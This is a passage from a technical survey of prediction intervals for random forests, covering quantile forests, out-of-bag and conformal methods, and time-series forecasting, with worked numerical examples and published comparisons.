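The weight may fall on too few cases. With fully grown bootstrap trees and one predictor, the four nearest cases have weights of 0.63, 0.23, 0.09 and 0.03, and all the others together have 0.02. The 95% interval then runs from the lowest to the highest of the four nearest outcomes. If the conditional mean is flat and the noise is the same everywhere, this interval contains a new outcome with probability 60%, however much data we collect.

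Larger leaves cause the opposite problem, because they mix cases with different conditional means. Those differences may average out in the forecast, but they remain in the estimated distribution. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the conditional means of the weighted cases have a standard deviation of 2, the estimated distribution has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, and the interval is more than twice as wide as it would be with the noise alone.

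In Meinshausen's own tests on five data sets, average coverage of 95% intervals ranged from 90.2% to 98.6%.

### Intervals from out-of-bag errors

Zhang and colleagues use one distribution of errors for every forecast:

1. Grow one forest on all n cases.
2. Subtract each training case's out-of-bag prediction from its outcome.
3. Find the 5th and 95th percentiles of these n errors, for a 90% interval.
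4. Add both percentiles to the forecast for the new case.

If the errors look symmetric, they recommend using the forecast plus and minus the 90th percentile of the absolute errors instead.

Suppose 20 plots had these out-of-bag errors, in tonnes:

−2.9, −2.1, −1.7, −1.4, −1.2, −0.9, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.6, 3.4, 5.2

The 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors are −2.9 and 3.4, so a forecast of 9 tonnes has an interval from 6.1 to 12.4 tonnes. The symmetric version uses the 90th percentile of the absolute errors, which is the 18th smallest of the 20 values. The three largest are 2.9, 3.4 and 5.2, so the 18th is 2.9 and the interval is 9 ± 2.9 tonnes.

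With so few errors, the exact rank matters. If a new absolute error is equally likely to take any of the 21 places among the other 20, it is below the 18th with probability 18/21, or 86%. Using the 19th gives 19/21, or 90.5%, and an interval of 9 ± 3.4. The general rule is to take the value with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal level and the brackets mean rounding up. For 95%, this is the largest error, 5.2. For 99%, the rule asks for the 21st of 20 errors, so no finite interval is possible. At least 99 cases are necessary for that level.

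The normal interval from the same errors uses their root mean square, 1.93, which gives 9 ± 3.2 at 90% and 9 ± 3.8 at 95%, so the single error of 5.2 makes more difference at 95%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that all four kinds of coverage, marginal and pointwise, approach the nominal level if the cases are independent draws from one population, the noise has the same continuous distribution at all predictor values, and the forest's forecasts and out-of-bag predictions approach the conditional mean as data accumulate. The second condition excludes data in which the noise variance changes with the predictors, and researchers have proved the third mainly for simplified forests.

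### Split conformal intervals

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, needs no assumption about the noise or the quality of the forecast. The original method requires a great deal of computation, but a 2018 version by Jing Lei and colleagues is simple:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Grow a forest on the first half.
3. Compute its absolute errors on the second half.
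4. Take the error with rank $\lceil (n/2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
5. Add it to and subtract it from the first-half forest's forecast for the new case.

The only requirement is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but a time series generally is not. The error for the new case is then equally likely to take any place among the n/2 held-out errors. If the errors have no ties, marginal coverage satisfies

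$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \text{coverage}\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{2}{n+2}$$

With 1,000 cases, a 90% interval has an average coverage over training sets of between 90% and 90.2%. The coverage of a single fitted interval varies from split to split, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points when there are 500 held-out errors.

To get the guarantee, the forest is trained on only half the data. In the running example, where the noise variance is 25, halving the data would double the sampling variance from 4 to 8 and make the interval √(33/29) times as wide, or about 7% wider. Halving the data does more harm when more data would also have reduced bias. A small data set can also leave too few held-out errors for a finite 95% interval, as when 20 cases leave only ten.

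### The jackknife+ and the jackknife+-after-bootstrap

An interval based on leave-one-out errors uses all the data, but it has no comparable guarantee. For example, an absurd algorithm could predict 0.5 when it has an even number of training cases and 100 when it has an odd number. If there are 21 cases and all outcomes lie between 0 and 1, each leave-one-out fit uses 20 cases and predicts 0.5, so every error is at most 0.5. The forecast from all 21 cases is 100, so the interval is at most 100 ± 0.5 and never contains an outcome.

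Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, solve this problem by using the leave-one-out models for the new forecast too. Let $\hat\theta_{(-i)}(x)$ be the forecast for the new case from the model without case i, and $R_i$ that model's absolute error on case i. The interval runs from

$$\text{the }\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor\text{-th smallest of }\ \hat\theta_{(-i)}(x)-R_i$$

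to

$$\text{the }\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest of }\ \hat\theta_{(-i)}(x)+R_i$$

where the first pair of brackets means rounding down. In the absurd example, every $\hat\theta_{(-i)}(x)$ is 0.5, and the interval works.

The guaranteed coverage is $1-2\alpha$ for any regression method and any distribution of the data. A nominal 95% interval therefore has a guaranteed coverage of only 90%, and guaranteeing 95% requires a nominal level of 97.5%. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) notes that the factor of two is unavoidable without further assumptions. That factor applies in the worst case, and Barber and colleagues expect coverage close to $1-\alpha$ in practice.

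The jackknife+ needs n separate forests, each fitted without one case. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, fit a single forest and replace each of the n forests with the trees that omitted the same case. The formula stays the same, with out-of-bag errors and forecasts in place of leave-one-out ones. The $1-2\alpha$ guarantee still holds if the number of trees is drawn at random from a binomial distribution. The number has to vary because the proof uses a hypothetical forest resampled from n + 1 cases, including the new one, and keeps only the trees that happen to omit the new case.

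For most forests, leaving out one case hardly changes the forecast, so the jackknife+-after-bootstrap interval is almost the same as the symmetric out-of-bag interval. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap interval takes more computation, because it uses n forecasts for each new case instead of one.

### Stability as a reason to trust out-of-bag errors

Wang and colleagues show why the simpler out-of-bag interval usually works. They call a forest stable if leaving out the trees that used any one case has only a small probability, at most ν, of changing a new forecast by more than a small amount ε. They prove that standard forests, including those that choose cuts greedily from the outcomes, are stable if the squared outcome doesn't have a heavy tail.

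Their coverage proof starts by treating the new outcome as known, which gives n + 1 cases. For each case, an infinite forest trained on the other n forecasts the outcome, and the resulting errors are exchangeable, as in the conformal argument. Stability then allows the proof to replace these forests with ones trained without the new case. With enough trees, finite forests can replace the infinite ones. Each replacement slightly widens the interval and slightly lowers the guaranteed coverage.

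The theorem does not require the forest to approach the conditional mean or the noise to be the same everywhere. If the distribution of forecast errors also stays smooth as n grows, the ordinary out-of-bag interval has the correct marginal coverage in the limit.

The bound for a given n is much less useful. If outcomes lie between −10 and 10 and there are infinitely many trees, ν is about $172/(n\varepsilon^2)$, and the guaranteed coverage is up to $2\sqrt\nu$ below the nominal level. With 1,000 cases and ε = 1, a nominal 95% interval widened by 1 on each side has guaranteed coverage of 12%. Reducing the shortfall to one percentage point would take about seven million cases.

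Real forests are far more stable than the bound suggests. Wang and colleagues trained forests of 1,000 trees on half of each of four data sets and compared their forecasts with those of the out-of-bag subforests. In all four, errors on new data had a similar distribution to out-of-bag errors. The distributions were also similar in a simulation with outcomes too heavy-tailed to have a mean, a case the theorem does not cover.

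| Interval | Models needed | Conditions beyond independent cases | Guaranteed marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest | One forest | Regularity conditions on trees and data | Approaches 1 − α, also pointwise |
| Out-of-bag errors | One forest | Constant noise and a consistent forest, or stability and smooth errors | Approaches 1 − α |
| Split conformal | One forest on half the data | None | At least 1 − α |
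| Jackknife+ | n forests | None | At least 1 − 2α |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | One forest, n forecasts per new case | Random number of trees | At least 1 − 2α |

### Ninety simulations and sixty data sets

Zhang and colleagues compared out-of-bag, split conformal and quantile forest intervals in 90 simulated scenarios with ten predictors and a nominal level of 90%. The scenarios combined:

- three conditional means: the sum $x_1+x_2$, the peaked function $2e^{-|x_1|-|x_2|}$, and that function plus $x_1x_2$
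- three kinds of noise: normal, heavy-tailed, and normal with a variance that grows with the size of the conditional mean
- correlated or uncorrelated predictors
- 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 training cases

They simulated 200 training sets per scenario, grew 2,000 trees on each and tested the intervals on 500 new cases. Marginal coverage of the out-of-bag and split conformal intervals was very close to 90% in every scenario. Quantile forest intervals covered too much in some scenarios and too little in others. Out-of-bag intervals tended to be the narrowest, except where quantile forest intervals covered well below 90%.

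The results were similar on 60 real data sets, which had 96 to 45,730 cases and 3 to 100 predictors. For each data set, the researchers repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times. The out-of-bag and split conformal intervals had coverage centred on 90%, and the out-of-bag intervals were narrower on almost every data set. The quantile forest intervals had coverage far from 90% on many data sets. On data about the strength of concrete, their coverage also depended on the leaf size and the number of candidate predictors, while the coverage of the other two methods was stable.

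Pointwise coverage was worse. At the top of the peaked function, where all predictors are zero, all three methods covered too few outcomes, because a forest averages in cases from lower down and so its forecast is too low. Out-of-bag and split conformal intervals did especially badly there when the noise variance was unequal. With uncorrelated predictors, the noise variance is 2.33 at the peak and 1 on average. An interval of ±1.645 around a perfect forecast covers 90% of outcomes when the variance is 1, but it would cover only 72% at the peak. Where all predictors equal 1, the variance is 0.75 and the same interval would cover 94%.

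Quantile forests usually had better pointwise coverage when the noise was unequal, because their intervals can widen where there is more noise. Their intervals were still too low at the peak, because they use the same weights as the forecast.

### Local errors

An interval with 95% marginal coverage can miss every outcome in a group that makes up 5% of cases.

Lu and Hardin simulated a less extreme version in which the conditional mean was zero everywhere and the noise had a standard deviation of $x_1^2$. The predictor $x_1$ lay between −1/3 and 1/3 for 90% of cases and could reach −1 or 1 for the rest. The out-of-bag intervals had 94.9% marginal coverage and an average width of 0.84. At $x_1=1$, where the standard deviation is 1, no interval of that width can cover more than 33% of outcomes. At $x_1=1/3$, an interval of that width centered on the mean extends almost four standard deviations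 to each side.

Their remedy is to weight the out-of-bag errors with the same leaf-sharing weights they use to estimate the squared error. They then add the weighted percentiles of these errors to the forecast to get the ends of the interval.

In the example with 20 errors, suppose the plots with the five largest positive errors are the most similar to the new plot and have weights of 0.1 each, while the other 15 have weights of 1/30 each. For a 90% interval, the weighted 5th and 95th percentiles are −2.1 and 5.2, so the interval moves from 6.1–12.4 to 6.9–14.2. The weighted mean error is 1.17, which suggests that the forecast of 9 tonnes is too low for plots like this one. Using local errors can therefore correct for bias as well as unequal noise.

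Lu and Hardin tested 95% intervals on six simulated and three real data sets, with 1,000 repetitions each. The split conformal intervals in this test also adjusted their width to the local noise. The table gives coverage and, in brackets, average width for four of the simulations.

| Simulated data | Quantile forest | Split conformal | Out-of-bag errors | Weighted out-of-bag errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
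| Five clusters with different means and noise | 93.0% (15.2) | 95.0% (15.7) | 94.9% (15.8) | 94.5% (13.9) |
| Step of 20, with 5% of cases on the lower side | 94.4% (9.2) | 95.1% (9.2) | 94.9% (8.3) | 94.5% (8.2) |
| Curved mean, five relevant predictors | 99.2% (36.3) | 95.0% (22.2) | 94.9% (23.3) | 96.9% (22.0) |
| Constant mean, noise SD $x_1^2$ | 96.0% (0.82) | 95.1% (0.79) | 94.9% (0.84) | 96.7% (0.83) |

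The marginal figures differ little, except that the quantile forest's intervals are very wide in the third row. The limits at particular predictor values differ much more. Only the weighted method placed the upper limit correctly on the sparse side of the step. It also followed changes in the true limits best in the simulations with five clusters and with a constant mean.

Lu and Hardin prove consistency only for a stricter version, which uses one third of the data for the forecasts, another third to build the trees that determine the weights, and the last third to supply the errors. The practical version uses all the data for all three steps and performed about equally well in their simulations. Local weighting leaves fewer errors for estimating each percentile, and it doesn't account for differences in noise that the trees' splits don't reflect.

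### Boosted forests

Alakuş, Larocque and Labbe (2021), in *RFpredInterval*, combine local errors with Ghosal and Hooker's bias correction:

1. Grow a forest and compute its out-of-bag errors.
2. Grow a second forest that predicts those errors from the same predictors.
3. Add the two forecasts, both for the new case and, using out-of-bag predictions, for every training case.
4. Recompute the training errors with the combined forecasts.
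5. Collect the errors of cases that share a leaf with the new case in the second forest, in trees that did not train on them.
6. Find the shortest interval that contains 95% of these errors, and add it to the combined forecast.

A final calibration step checks coverage by cross-validation and, if necessary, changes the nominal level until coverage is close to 95%. Without this step, the intervals were slightly narrower, but their coverage varied more and sometimes fell below 94%.

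The second forest helps most when bias is large relative to the noise. In Lu and Hardin's simulations with 200 cases and a curved mean, it reduced the mean squared error from 7.0 to 4.0 when the noise variance was 1. With a noise variance of 100, it increased the error from 112 to 120, because it was mostly fitting noise.

Alakuş and colleagues compared 11 methods in 28 simulated scenarios, with 500 repetitions each, and on 13 real prediction tasks. One of the methods, a classical normal interval, treats the outcomes of training cases that share leaves with the new case as a sample from a normal distribution and uses their standard deviation. The table shows the range of average coverage for six methods at a nominal 95%. The last column gives each method's average width relative to that of the out-of-bag intervals, as a median over the 13 real tasks.

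| Method | Coverage, simulated | Coverage, real | Relative width, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bag errors | 94.3–95.5% | 94.6–95.0% | 1 |
| Split conformal | 94.2–95.9% | 95.0–95.9% | 1.18 |
| Quantile forest | 95.2–99.5% | 95.6–99.2% | 1.46 |
| Weighted out-of-bag errors | 93.7–97.8% | 92.9–98.7% | 0.90 |
| Boosted forest | 94.2–95.8% | 93.9–95.7% | 0.76 |
| Normal interval from nearby outcomes | 94.1–95.7% | 94.9–95.4% | 0.95 |

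The boosted intervals were about a quarter narrower than the out-of-bag intervals on the typical real task, with almost the same coverage. For the heating load of buildings, they were 64% narrower. The comparison somewhat favours the boosted intervals, because the researchers calibrated them and the normal intervals but not the other four. The boosted intervals also took longer to compute, at about 21 seconds in one simulation with 200 training cases and 1,000 new ones, compared with a quarter of a second for the out-of-bag intervals.

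These results all concern marginal coverage, so they don't show whether boosted intervals have the right coverage at a peak. The bias correction should help there, but the simulations did not test this.

### How much the normal curve matters

The same comparison tests the normal assumption almost directly. Alakuş and colleagues built a normal interval and a percentile interval from the same nearby outcomes, and calibrated both. The normal intervals were narrower in all 28 simulated scenarios and in 11 of the 13 real tasks, with similar coverage. A standard deviation uses all the nearby outcomes, while extreme percentiles depend on a few, some of which may come from cases with a different conditional mean.

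Predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, was the exception. The normal intervals averaged 8.1 wide, compared with 6.8 for the percentile intervals and 6.7 for the shortest intervals containing the required share of nearby outcomes. Coverage was about 95% for all three, so the normal intervals were about a fifth wider than necessary.

In these data, the scale of the interval usually mattered more than its shape. In a demonstration on house prices, calibration lowered the nominal level of the normal interval from 95% to 86%, and 96.2% of the test prices still fell inside. The normal multiplier is 1.96 at 95% and 1.48 at 86%, so the uncalibrated interval would have been about a third wider. The standard deviation of nearby outcomes overstates forecast error because it includes differences between their conditional means.

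The prediction intervals in O'Connell's February 2026 comparison also use a multiplier of 1.96, and those based on his own variance estimate covered slightly less than 95% of new outcomes. He attributes the shortfall to the normal quantile, because the way trees adapt to the data gives forecast errors slightly heavier tails. Random error of about 20% in the estimated variance would explain it equally well. The infinitesimal jackknife intervals used the same multiplier, so their larger shortfall must come mainly from the variance estimate. His comparison did not include intervals from out-of-bag errors.

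### Nearest neighbours chosen by the forest

Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, propose a simpler local interval called RF-FIRE. They measure how close two cases are by the weight one has in the forecast for the other. The method takes the k training cases closest to the new one and adds the percentiles of their out-of-bag errors to the forecast. By default, k is the number of training cases with nonzero weight. If k includes all n training cases, the result is the ordinary out-of-bag interval.

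The number of neighbours, k, balances local detail against noise. With 20 neighbours, even the full range of their errors covers only about 90% of new errors. With 200, about five errors lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. Rhodes and colleagues found that around 200 neighbours, or about 3% of the average data set, were generally enough to reach the intended coverage. Intervals built from neighbours' errors were also typically narrower than those built from all the errors.

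They tested the method on 35 data sets, at five nominal levels from 70% to 99%, and summarised the results with a score:

$$\frac{1}{\text{width}\times\left(1+|\text{coverage}-\text{target}|\right)}$$

RF-FIRE averaged 1.97, ordinary out-of-bag intervals 1.85 and quantile forests 1.76, with higher scores being better.

This is weak evidence, because intervals that are too narrow can score higher than correct ones. For normal errors, reducing coverage from 95% to 85% makes an interval 27% narrower but adds only a 10% penalty, so the score rises by 24%. An interval with 93% coverage would score 6% higher than one with the correct 95%, which is close to RF-FIRE's advantage of 7% over out-of-bag intervals. Separate figures for coverage and width on each data set would make a fairer comparison.

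### Tuning a forest for quantiles

Settings that minimise the error of the mean forecast may also be poor for estimating percentiles. Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025), in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*, tune the forest for each percentile separately. For the 10th percentile, the procedure is:

1. Grow a forest for each combination of leaf size and number of candidate predictors.
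2. Compute an out-of-bag estimate of the 10th percentile for each training case.
3. Find the share of training outcomes at or below their own estimate.
4. Choose the settings for which this share is closest to 10%.

If 130 of 1,000 outcomes are at or below their estimates, the share is 13% and the loss is 0.03. For a prediction interval, the researchers pair every forest for the lower limit with every forest for the upper limit and choose the narrowest pair that reaches the required coverage out of bag. With ten predictors and five leaf sizes, there are 50 forests and 2,500 pairs. Some pairs may reach the required coverage by luck, so coverage of new outcomes could be slightly lower.

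They tested the procedure in 108 simulated scenarios, with ten training sets each. The scenarios differed in the number of cases (300 to 2,500), the number and type of predictors, and signal strength. Tuning for mean squared error usually put the 10th percentile too high and, by symmetry, the 90th too low, which makes intervals too narrow. The default settings were right on average, but their results varied more across data sets. Tuning for quantiles gave the smallest and least variable errors in coverage, but on many data sets even the best available settings left some error.

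Every simulation with fully observed outcomes had a linear conditional mean and normal noise with a constant standard deviation of 1.2. The ordinary out-of-bag interval suits those conditions well, so the simulations do little to test the main advantage of quantile forests. The tuning also targets marginal coverage, so coverage can still be wrong at particular predictor values.

### No standard error for the conditional mean

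None of these methods gives a standard error for the forecast as an estimate of the conditional mean, because they combine noise, bias and sampling error into one distribution. In the running example, the noise variance of 25 and the sampling variance of 4 add up to 29, which gives a 95% prediction interval of ±10.55. If the variances were 28 and 1, the prediction interval would be the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the expected ensemble prediction would narrow from ±3.92 to ±1.96.

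A farmer therefore can't test whether average yield differs between two doses by checking whether their prediction intervals overlap. The intervals may overlap almost completely even when there are enough data to estimate both averages precisely. To compare the averages, the farmer needs a standard error from the jackknife, subsampling or repeated ensembles, along with some way of dealing with bias.

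## Forecasting time series and beyond the range of the data

The prediction intervals in the previous section assume that cases are independent, or at least exchangeable. Time series such as hourly electricity demand, monthly sales and the yearly yield of a single field do not meet this assumption. Errors in neighbouring periods tend to be similar, the series may move outside its past range, and the process that produces it may change.

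### Dependence and standard errors

A simple model of dependent errors is the first-order autoregression, in which each error is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a new independent shock. Errors j periods apart then have correlation $\varphi^j$. If each error has variance σ², the average of a long run of n errors has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{j\ge1}\varphi^j\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

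With φ = 0.6, the last factor is 4. An ordinary bootstrap resamples single cases, which destroys their order, so it estimates the variance as σ²/n. The standard error is then half what it should be, and a nominal 95% interval has about 67% coverage.

How much correlated errors affect a forest depends on which cases share a leaf. If the trees split on time, a leaf holds consecutive cases, and the variance of its average can approach four times what it would be with independent errors. If they split on the month, a leaf might hold one January from each year. Errors twelve months apart have a correlation of only 0.002, so the variance of that leaf's average is almost the same as with independent errors.

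Dependence can also make out-of-bag errors too small. Suppose the trees split on time and the conditional mean is flat. When a tree omits one period, it may predict that period from the average of its two neighbours, whose errors are similar to its own. With φ = 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.48σ². A forecast of the distant future from the average of the last two periods has an expected squared error of 1.8σ², so a 95% normal interval based on the out-of-bag errors would cover 69% of outcomes.

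We could instead predict each period using only trees trained without that period or its neighbours. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) modifies the jackknife for time series in a similar way. But in an ordinary bagged ensemble, only about 0.7% of trees omit any given five consecutive cases.

### Resampling blocks of cases

Block resampling draws runs of consecutive cases instead of single cases. *The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand* (2025) sets out a version for forests. With 100 months and blocks of 12, the steps are:

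1. List all 89 runs of 12 consecutive months.
2. Draw nine of them with replacement and join them into a series of 108 months.
3. Cut the series to 100 months and grow a tree on it as usual.
4. Repeat for every tree and average the forecasts.

With blocks of 24, about 31% of trees would omit any given five consecutive cases, which makes it practical to leave out neighbours.

Blocks also preserve most of the dependence that a standard error must reflect. For the average of a long series with φ = 0.6, blocks of length ℓ give an expected variance estimate of

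$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(4-\frac{7.5\,(1-0.6^{\ell})}{\ell}\right)$$

| Block length | Estimated variance ÷ independent value (correct ratio: 4) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 89% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 92% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 95% |

Longer blocks capture more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from, so the estimate becomes noisier. *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) notes that block length must increase with the sample size for intervals to reach the correct coverage.

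The jackknife formulas need adjusting too. For non-overlapping blocks, the infinitesimal jackknife should use the number of times each block was drawn and add one squared covariance per block. Adding one per case would count each block ℓ times.

Published tests of block-resampled forests mostly concern accuracy. In *Random Forests for Time Series*, Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023) forecast a university building's hourly electricity use a day ahead. Block resampling reduced the root mean squared error by up to 11% compared with an ordinary forest, and blocks of about 24 hours worked best. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the training data first, which is good evidence that it came from preserving the data's order.

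The results were less consistent on thousands of series from two forecasting competitions. Block resampling gave a lower percentage error on 57% to 59% of the series from one competition and 49% to 52% from the other, depending on how the researchers chose the block length. They did not measure interval coverage.

Fokam, Jentsch and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Sieve Bootstrap for the Random Forest and a simulation-based comparison with rangerts*, argue that neither single-case nor block resampling fully reflects how a series arises. They fit an autoregression, resample its residuals and build new series from them. *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025) gives the series a new set of random weights for each tree. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's current GDP growth, keeps the ordinary bootstrap because block resampling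 and added lags would complicate a one-step-ahead forecast.

Theory offers limited help with intervals. *Random forests for time-dependent processes* (Goehry, 2020) extended earlier proofs to stationary time series, showing that forests approach the conditional mean when the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart in time. This result supports the forecast but does not give a valid standard error.

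### Why trees cannot follow a trend

Because a forest's forecast is a weighted average of training outcomes, it cannot exceed the largest of them:

$$\hat\theta(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)Y_i\le\max_i Y_i$$

*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives the example of corn yields, where a forest can never forecast a record crop, even if yields have been rising for decades.

Suppose a series has risen by 2 every period, from 2 in period 1 to 100 in period 50, and we want to forecast period 60. If the trend continues, the outcome will be 120. A fully grown tree that splits on time puts period 60 in the same leaf as the latest period in its bootstrap sample. About 63% of trees forecast 100, 23% forecast 98 and 9% forecast 96, and the average over all trees is 98.8.

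| Interval for period 60 | Limits |
|---|---|
| 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the trees' predictions | 94 to 100 |
| ±1.96 standard errors from the infinitesimal jackknife | 96.4 to 101.3 |
| ± the largest out-of-bag error | 95.7 to 102.0 |
| ±1.96 member spreads | 95.1 to 102.6 |

Every interval misses 120 by more than 17. The trees agree because they all use the last few periods, so their agreement is not evidence that the forecast is right. Out-of-bag errors don't reveal the problem either, because most omitted periods have neighbours on both sides. Even for period 50, the out-of-bag error is only 3.2. The forecast for period 100 would also be 98.8, with the same intervals.

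### Differencing, detrending and linear leaves

One remedy is to forecast changes instead of levels. Every change in the example is 2, so the forest predicts 2 for each of the next ten periods, and adding these changes to 100 gives a forecast of 120 for the tenth.

The interval then depends on the kind of noise. If each change has an independent error with standard deviation s, the ten-period total has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2, times s. If the outcomes instead scatter independently around a fixed line with variance σ², each change has variance 2σ², and treating ten changes as independent gives a total variance of 20σ². The true error variance is only 2σ², because the noise in the intermediate periods cancels, so the interval would be 3.2 times too wide. Measuring the errors of past ten-period forecasts directly avoids choosing between these models.

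Detrending fits a line, fits the forest to the residuals, and adds the line back. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) applies this kind of decomposition with boosted trees to 1,941 days of rising sales. The interval should include uncertainty about the line. With 50 periods and independent noise, the line's forecast for period 60 has a variance of 0.13σ². With autocorrelated noise (φ = 0.6), the variance is roughly 0.5σ², and a nominal 95% interval that allows only for noise around the line covers about 89%. If the trend itself changes, coverage can be much worse.

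A tree can also fit a linear model in each leaf. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) proposes an ensemble of such trees for extrapolation. In the noiseless example, a line fitted in a leaf containing the last ten periods would correctly forecast 120. But with independent noise, the line's forecast ten periods ahead has a variance of 2.6σ², about 20 times that of a line fitted to all 50 periods. Averaging over trees reduces this variance little if they all rely on the same recent periods.

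*Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) reports that a forest can predict outside its training range if it also receives forecasts from a linear model. An ordinary forest cannot do this just by using those forecasts as predictors, because its leaves still average training outcomes. The linear forecast has to enter the output another way. For example, the forest can predict the linear model's errors, which are then added to the linear forecast.

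### Ensemble batch prediction intervals

For a series without a strong trend, the main difficulty is that the size of the errors may change over time. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, adapted out-of-bag intervals to this problem. Their method, EnbPI, works as follows:

1. Fit B models, such as trees or whole forests, to bootstrap samples of the T training periods.
2. Compute each training period's out-of-bag error.
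3. Forecast the next period by averaging the models.
4. Find the shortest range that contains the required share of the T most recent errors, and add it to the forecast.
5. When new outcomes arrive, add their errors and drop the oldest ones.

Step 5 widens the intervals after a run of large errors and narrows them after a run of small ones. The method never refits the models. Xu and Xie call the resampling a block bootstrap, but they use T blocks for T cases, so each block is a single case.

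Their theory assumes that the outcome is a fixed function of the predictors plus an error. The errors must have a stable distribution, and any dependence between them must fade quickly enough. The models must also approach the true function, which a forest cannot do beyond its range. For independent errors, coverage differs from the nominal level by at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16T)}{T}}$$

plus a term for the models' estimation error. With 1,000 periods, the first term is already 1.18, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to one percentage point would take about 29 million periods.

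Xu and Xie got much better coverage on real data than the bound guarantees. They forecast hourly solar radiation in Atlanta with a 90% coverage target. EnbPI covered 87% to 88% of outcomes with weather predictors and 89% to 91% with past radiation alone. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which does not update its errors, covered 75% to 82%.

In another test with forests, adding the hour of the day as a predictor cut the average width of EnbPI intervals from 100 to 50 with the largest training set, and raised coverage from 86% to 90%. Improving the forecast can therefore help more than refining the interval method.

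### Methods that respond to patterns in the errors

EnbPI pools recent errors and ignores their order. With φ = 0.6, an error of +5 is followed by an error that averages +3 and has a standard deviation 20% below usual, so the interval should move up and narrow. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) introduced SPCI, which predicts the percentiles of the next error from recent errors, for example with a quantile forest.

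Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, responds to misses instead. It changes the nominal miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every forecast:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

where the miss is 1 if the interval failed and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, and a second lowers it to 1%. A third makes it negative, and the next eight intervals are infinitely wide.

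The average miss rate over T periods is within 2/(γT) of the target for any data. With γ = 0.05, this bound is four percentage points after 1,000 periods. But coverage alone is a poor measure of a method's value, because a method could satisfy this guarantee by giving infinite intervals 90% of the time and useless ones otherwise.

In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) tested these ideas on forests with 200 training periods and noise of varying dependence. EnbPI lost coverage as autoregressive dependence increased, but reached the 90% target when dependence lasted only one period. Their method, AgACI, combines adaptive intervals with different values of γ. It covered at least 89.8% throughout, but it produced more infinite intervals.

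More recent results show how uneven coverage can be. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) used forests of 100 trees to forecast, one hour ahead, the output of a Texas wind farm and bicycle rentals in Washington. They divided the predictor values into four regions and measured coverage in each against a 90% target.

| Method | Wind: overall | Wind: regions | Bicycles: overall | Bicycles: regions |
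|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnbPI | 91% | 73–94% | 91% | 83–100% |
| SPCI | 75% | 58–77% | 74% | 64–88% |
| Adaptive conformal | 91% | 76–93% | 90% | 80–100% |
| TRACK-Abs | 91% | 89–91% | 90% | 88–91% |

He and Yang's method, TRACK-Abs, gives more weight to past errors from periods with similar predictor values. Its coverage was more even than that of EnbPI, and its intervals were about as wide on average.

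SPCI's low coverage contrasts with its results in Xu and Xie's own solar tests, where it covered 89% to 90% with narrower intervals than EnbPI. But it covered only 86% in He and Yang's simulation with independent, constant noise. Its coverage may be low because it searches for the shortest interval among noisy percentile estimates, which favours intervals that are too short. On this evidence EnbPI is the safer choice, but its overall coverage can hide large differences between regions.

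### Forecasting further ahead

Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, the number of periods between forecast and outcome. The table shows what happens if we use one-period errors for every horizon, both for an autoregression with φ = 0.6 and for a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. We assume normal shocks and the best possible forecasts.

| Periods ahead | Error SD ÷ one-period SD: autoregression | Same: random walk | Coverage of 95% interval: autoregression | Same: random walk |
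|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 88% | 62% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.16 | 88% | 46% |

The remedy is to forecast past values at each horizon, using only the data available when each forecast would have been made, and build each interval from the errors at its horizon. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series up to 12 months ahead. Intervals built from separate errors for each horizon reached the 90% coverage target and had the best combined score for width and misses. Coverage for EnbPI and SPCI was below the target.

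Normal intervals came second in that comparison and also reached the target. The forecasts came from ARIMA, a classical time series model that supplies a standard error for each horizon, so the result does not apply to normal intervals from trees. It suggests, though, that using the right error size for each horizon matters more than avoiding normal quantiles.

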